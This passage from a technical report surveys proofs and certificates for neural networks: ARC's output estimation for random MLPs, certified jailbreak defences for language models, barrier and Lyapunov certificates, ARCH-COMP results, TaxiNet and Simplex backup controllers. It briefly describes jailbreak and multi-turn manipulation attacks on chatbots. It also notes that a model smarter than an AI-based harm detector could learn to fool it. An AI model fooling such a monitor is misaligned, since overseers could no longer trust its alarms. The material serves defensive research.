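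The group's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any kind of network, some mechanistic method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computation. The method may also need an explanation of the network's structure, which could be as long as the network and just as hard for people to understand.

ARC's strongest result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a simple network in which every value in one layer feeds into every value in the next. The method works as follows:

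1. Start with the known distribution of the inputs, which in this case follow independent bell curves.
2. For each layer, estimate the averages, variances and correlations of its values from those of the layer before. More detailed versions also track how three or four values vary together.
3. Report the average at the last layer.

The method never runs an input through the network. On networks 256 values wide, its best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's mean squared error with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that for any fixed depth, the method beats sampling on average if the network is wide enough, but the proof covers only certain networks and fairly accurate estimates.

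The method did especially well on rare events, which matter most for safety. In one test, it estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as taking 5,695 samples. For events with a chance of around one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30%. That many samples would almost certainly not have included such an event.

However, all these networks had random weights rather than trained ones. Training creates structure that makes independence a bad assumption. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the remaining step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. It also started a public contest to improve the estimates. According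 to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the contest's second phase used networks 1,024 values wide and 16 layers deep and closed in October 2026.

A hostile network might defeat any analysis of its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher explains that the group therefore hopes to watch training and record structure as it forms, but adds that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

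Christiano (2026), in *returning to arc*, divides the programme into two bets, that everything a network does has an explanation and that finding it is not much harder than training the network. He thinks the first is very likely to be true and the second less than 50% likely. Nobody can currently predict from GPT-5.6's workings how often it will solve simple, randomly generated maths problems, although anyone can measure this by running it. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

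### Certificates for language models

Much narrower certificates already exist for large language models. Verifiers that analyze a network's internals still work only on tiny transformers, but randomized smoothing works on a model of any size. Its main limits are the number of times the model must be run and the range of text changes a certificate covers.

SmoothLLM defends chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. It runs the chatbot on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) allows for a small probability that the altered attack still succeeds. The guarantee still depends on how fragile the attack is, which people have to estimate from data. It also doesn't cover attacks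 that manipulate a chatbot over several turns of conversation, which can raise success rates by up to 32 percentage points.

Other certificates cover changes of wording. Earlier methods deleted words at random. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses attackers who replace words with synonyms, and filters out random rewordings that have drifted from the original meaning. Replacing words with synonyms is closer to a change that people would consider harmless, but an attacker can also rewrite the whole request or translate it into another language.

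*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, rather than changes chosen by an attacker. Such changes can shift a model's internal values in a consistent direction, and correcting for that shift lets more examples be certified. The paper leaves long answers to future work.

Long answers are hard to certify because a chatbot can phrase the same reply in countless ways, whereas a classifier has only a few possible labels. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents the first certificates for generated text, including an agent's calls to its tools. They cover tampering with the training data but not altered prompts.

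### No formal definition of "harmless"

A model can satisfy all of these guarantees and still give harmful answers, because they cover only whether its behaviour changes or whether a particular attack succeeds. Nobody has a formal definition of "harmless" that a proof could use. Local robustness doesn't need one, and neither did Gross and colleagues, who chose a task whose right answer is defined by arithmetic. The same paragraph of chemistry from a chatbot may help a student or a poisoner, so the words alone don't determine whether it is harmful.

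ARC's plan also needs a mathematical function that scores outputs or their consequences. The 2026 overview notes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, and calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. A detector built from other AI models could be a substitute, labeling each output as catastrophic or not. Because the detector is a computation, people could in principle prove or estimate how often it would raise an alarm. But ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it, and a very low rate of alarms would then be no evidence of safety.

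## Can proofs about a network and a model of its surroundings be combined?

When a network steers a vehicle, each output changes where the vehicle goes and therefore what the network sees next. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* that certificates for individual images do not show how such a system behaves over many steps. Closed-loop verification tries to determine this by combining proved limits on the network's output with a mathematical model of the machine it steers.

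### A vehicle that follows a line

Suppose a vehicle follows a painted line, and x(t) is its distance from the line in metres at step t, negative on the left and positive on the right. At each step the steering halves this offset, but the network misreads the camera image slightly, which adds an error e(t):

```
x(t+1) = 0.5 × x(t) + e(t)
```

Suppose also that someone has proved that e is at most 0.1 in either direction. If the vehicle starts within 0.2 metres of the line, half its offset is at most 0.1 and the error adds at most 0.1, so the new offset is again at most 0.2. The same argument applies to every later step, so the vehicle always stays within 0.2 metres of the line. "The offset is at most 0.2" is an invariant, like the equation in Hoare's division program.

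If the proved limit on e is 0.3, the argument fails because the offset could reach 0.4 metres after one step, and repeated errors in the same direction would push it towards 0.6. The vehicle might still stay within 0.2 metres if most errors are small or cancel out, but nobody has proved that it will.

The proof needs a limit on e that holds for every image the camera can deliver. No set of local certificates provides one, because each certificate covers only images very close to a particular picture and shows that the network's answer is stable, not that it is accurate. Even at 8 by 16 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are about 10^308 possible images, too many to check individually. Verifying them all as one region fails because nearly all of them are noise, with no correct offset to compare the answer with. Nobody has the exact description the proof would need of which images show the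 road from some real position.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

The task is easier if the network receives measurements such as position and speed instead of images, because engineers can then state the possible inputs as ranges. They still need an argument that covers every future step. According to the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), the most common certificates for this are barrier functions and Lyapunov functions.

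A barrier function h gives each state of the machine a number. For a machine that moves in steps, it must meet three conditions:

1. h is at least 0 in every starting state.
2. h is negative in every unsafe state.
3. If h is at least 0 now, it is at least 0 after the next step.

The machine can then never reach an unsafe state. If the vehicle starts within 0.2 metres of the line and any larger offset is unsafe, h(x) = 0.2 − |x| meets all three conditions when e is at most 0.1. For continuous motion, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the third condition with a limit on how fast h may fall. This limit shrinks to zero as h does.

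A Lyapunov function V, which shows that a machine settles at a target, must be 0 there and positive everywhere else, and must fall by at least some fixed fraction κ at each step. Without errors, V(x) = |x| works for the vehicle, with κ equal to 0.5. If errors can add up to ν to V at each step, a theorem in Li and colleagues' tutorial guarantees that V never exceeds a level ρ, provided it starts no higher and

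```
ν / κ ≤ ρ
```

For the vehicle, 0.1 / 0.5 is 0.2, which is the limit in the first example. With errors up to 0.3, the result is 0.6, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the vehicle stays within 0.2 metres.

Suitable functions are much harder to find for a real machine, so researchers train networks to propose them. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) describes a loop for doing this:

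1. A training program adjusts a network until it meets the barrier conditions on a sample of states.
2. A separate solver looks for any state, in or out of the sample, where the network breaks a condition.
3. If the solver finds one, the training program adds it to the sample and tries again.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is a valid barrier function.

In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model likewise proposes certificates and a solver or Lean checks them. However, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that general-purpose solvers scale poorly to deep networks. Li and colleagues instead use α,β-CROWN, which is faster.

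Engineers can also start from a proof about the machine. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes VerSAILLE, a method that derives a specification for a network from a set of control decisions proved safe in KeYmaera X, the prover used for ACAS X. Any network that meets this specification has the same safety guarantee, with no time limit. However, different programs check the proof about the machine and the proof about the network, and *Vancomycert* calls linking their evidence a central challenge.

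### ARCH-COMP 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP contest shows how well closed-loop verification works for networks that receive the machine's state directly. Many of its tools work forward in time from a range of starting states. They use bound propagation or a similar method to find every output the network could give, calculate where the machine could be one step later, and repeat.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. The machines have between 2 and 12 state variables, such as positions, speeds and angles, and no network has more than a thousand neurons (units such as ReLUs). These are some of the results:

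| Machine | State variables | Neurons | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind another car | 6 | 100 | Keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes | All four tools proved it |
| Mobile robot | 4 | 128 | Avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal in 6 seconds | Two tools proved it |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 192 | Settles at a target height within 5 seconds | Two tools proved it |
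| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 512 | Obeys a speed limit for 40 seconds | No tool settled it |

The spacecraft seemed stable in simulations, but the range of states that one tool calculated kept growing. The range calculated at each step is usually a little too wide, and the excess carries over into the next step. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the spacecraft's distance from its target.

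Training with verification in mind helps here too. The designers trained a second version of the robot's network on whole sets of nearby states instead of single states. All four tools proved the property for this network, and one took 2 seconds instead of nearly 7 minutes.

The contest also includes networks that imitate part of ACAS X, and the result for these depends on how the model represents the pilot. In one encounter, the aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet a second towards another aircraft about 130 feet below. If the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools prove that the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the ten seconds tested. With the same networks, the tools find a violation if the pilot always picks the worst permitted acceleration.

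### TaxiNet

None of these networks uses a camera. The best-studied network that does is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A simple controller uses the estimates to steer. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, which researchers tested in 30-second simulations. Julian and colleagues searched for the most likely sequences of image disturbances that would make a taxiing network fail, and found some that sent the aircraft off the runway.

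To get a proof, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a second network, a generator trained on 10,000 flight-simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as how visible the painted dashes are. Combined, the generator and the taxiing network have only four inputs, so a verifier can cover all of them.

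The team divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the range of steering angles the network could output, and the team used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. The team proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its heading is reasonably close to straight. It also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 degrees of straight gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

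The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but the generator is unlikely to reproduce any camera image exactly. The researchers therefore measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. In the worst mismatch, the angle of the runway's edge line was slightly off. This is good evidence that the generator resembles the simulator in those conditions, but it is not a proof about a real camera, other weather or another time of day. The task was also much simpler than the original one. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the team had reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels (216,000 numbers) to greyscale ones of 8 by 16 (128 numbers).

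In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) kept the full-size images and replaced both the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They estimated these rates by counting TaxiNet's mistakes on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was heading straight, for example, the network recognised this 67.5% of the time, reported a left turn 30.4% of the time and a right turn 2.1% of the time. A program called a probabilistic model checker used these rates to calculate the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway within a given number of steps.

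The calculation is exact only for the table it uses, which is an estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the result, but only for four steps within their two-hour limit. They assumed that the images were representative and that conditions would not change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how much these assumptions matter. When the aircraft was on the centreline and heading straight, TaxiNet classified 964 bright images correctly and mistook 44 for one particular turn. On dark images, it was correct on 499 and made the same mistake on 621.

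The table also treats errors at successive steps as independent, given the aircraft's true position and heading. Under that assumption, the probability of two false reports of a left turn in a row is about 9%. But on a dark taxiway the same poor lighting could cause both, so the real risk of a run of errors may be higher.

### Better models of the camera

If researchers can calculate a camera image from the vehicle's position using geometry alone, they don't need to train a generator to produce it. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) does this calculation for an aircraft approaching a runway. But geometry does not determine the lighting or the weather.

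In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so that a range of inputs corresponds to a range of real conditions. This generator reproduced unseen taxiing images more accurately than the earlier generators, but the researchers did not repeat the taxiing proof.

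They verified an emergency braking system instead, in which a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from 32-by-32-pixel images. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an older greyscale generator, their method proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464, whereas an earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. With their own colour generator, they have so far decided just over 80% of the cells.

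A more accurate network was harder to verify. In ten hours on a graphics processor, the method proved 120 cells safe for a network with an average distance error of 38 centimetres, but only 10 for one with an error of 17 centimetres. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces, and all their images came from a simulator.

### A verified backup controller

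Engineers don't need a proof about every image if they add a monitor and a fallback, like those in ModelPlex. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Lui Sha's work in 2001, an unverified controller normally runs the machine, and the fallback is a simpler, verified controller.

The monitor must switch early enough. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always keep the machine safe. Suppose the edge of the road is 0.5 metres from the painted line, and a mechanical stop on the steering limits e to 0.3 whatever the network sees. Starting on the line, the network could steer the vehicle to offsets of 0.3, 0.45 and then 0.525, which is off the road. Suppose the backup follows a buried cable with an error of at most 0.1. The monitor can use this rule:

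| Current offset | Who steers | Largest possible next offset |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 | The network | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.5 | The backup | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.35 |

The vehicle now stays on the road even if the network misreads every image. But the monitor has to measure the offset without using the network, and someone has to establish the limits on the steering and the cable sensor.

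The backup should also differ from the main controller, since identical copies of a program share the same faults. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, according to *Certified Control*.

Some designs do not need a verified backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes one that checks the controllers' proposals while the machine is running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that in such designs the machine can always return to the last plan that passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues proved that their design prevents collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them occasionally gave unsafe commands. Like the vehicle's backup, this design relies on an accurate model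 of how the machine moves.

### Proofs and measurements in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each, so a reader can see which claims have proofs and which depend on measurements. For the line-following vehicle without a backup, and with a generator in place of the camera, part of the case might look like this:

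| Claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| If e is at most 0.1, an offset within 0.2 metres stays there | Proof | An invalid step in the proof |
| e is at most 0.1 for every image the generator can produce | Proof by a verifier | A bug in the verifier, or rounding errors |
| The generator covers the images the camera delivers | Measurements on test images | New lighting, weather or road markings |
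| The vehicle moves as the equation predicts | Measurements in driving tests | Ice, worn tyres or a heavy load |

The conclusion depends on all four claims, so engineers cannot present it as proved. Suppose they test a million representative camera images and never find an error above 0.1. They can be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than about three images in a million. At 20 images a second, that could mean one such error roughly every four and a half hours.

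One such error would not necessarily cause an accident. An error of 0.3 could move the vehicle from 0.2 to 0.4 metres off the line, but if the next two errors are at most 0.1, the offset falls to at most 0.3 metres and then to at most 0.25. The engineers could therefore claim only that the vehicle very probably stays within 0.5 metres of the line, and support this with the equation and the measured error rate. They would also need evidence that large errors rarely occur in quick succession.

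If the vehicle moves to a darker road, both proofs remain valid, but the engineers need new camera images to recheck the third claim. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes using recorded runs from the new surroundings to assess whether a guarantee from the old ones still applies.
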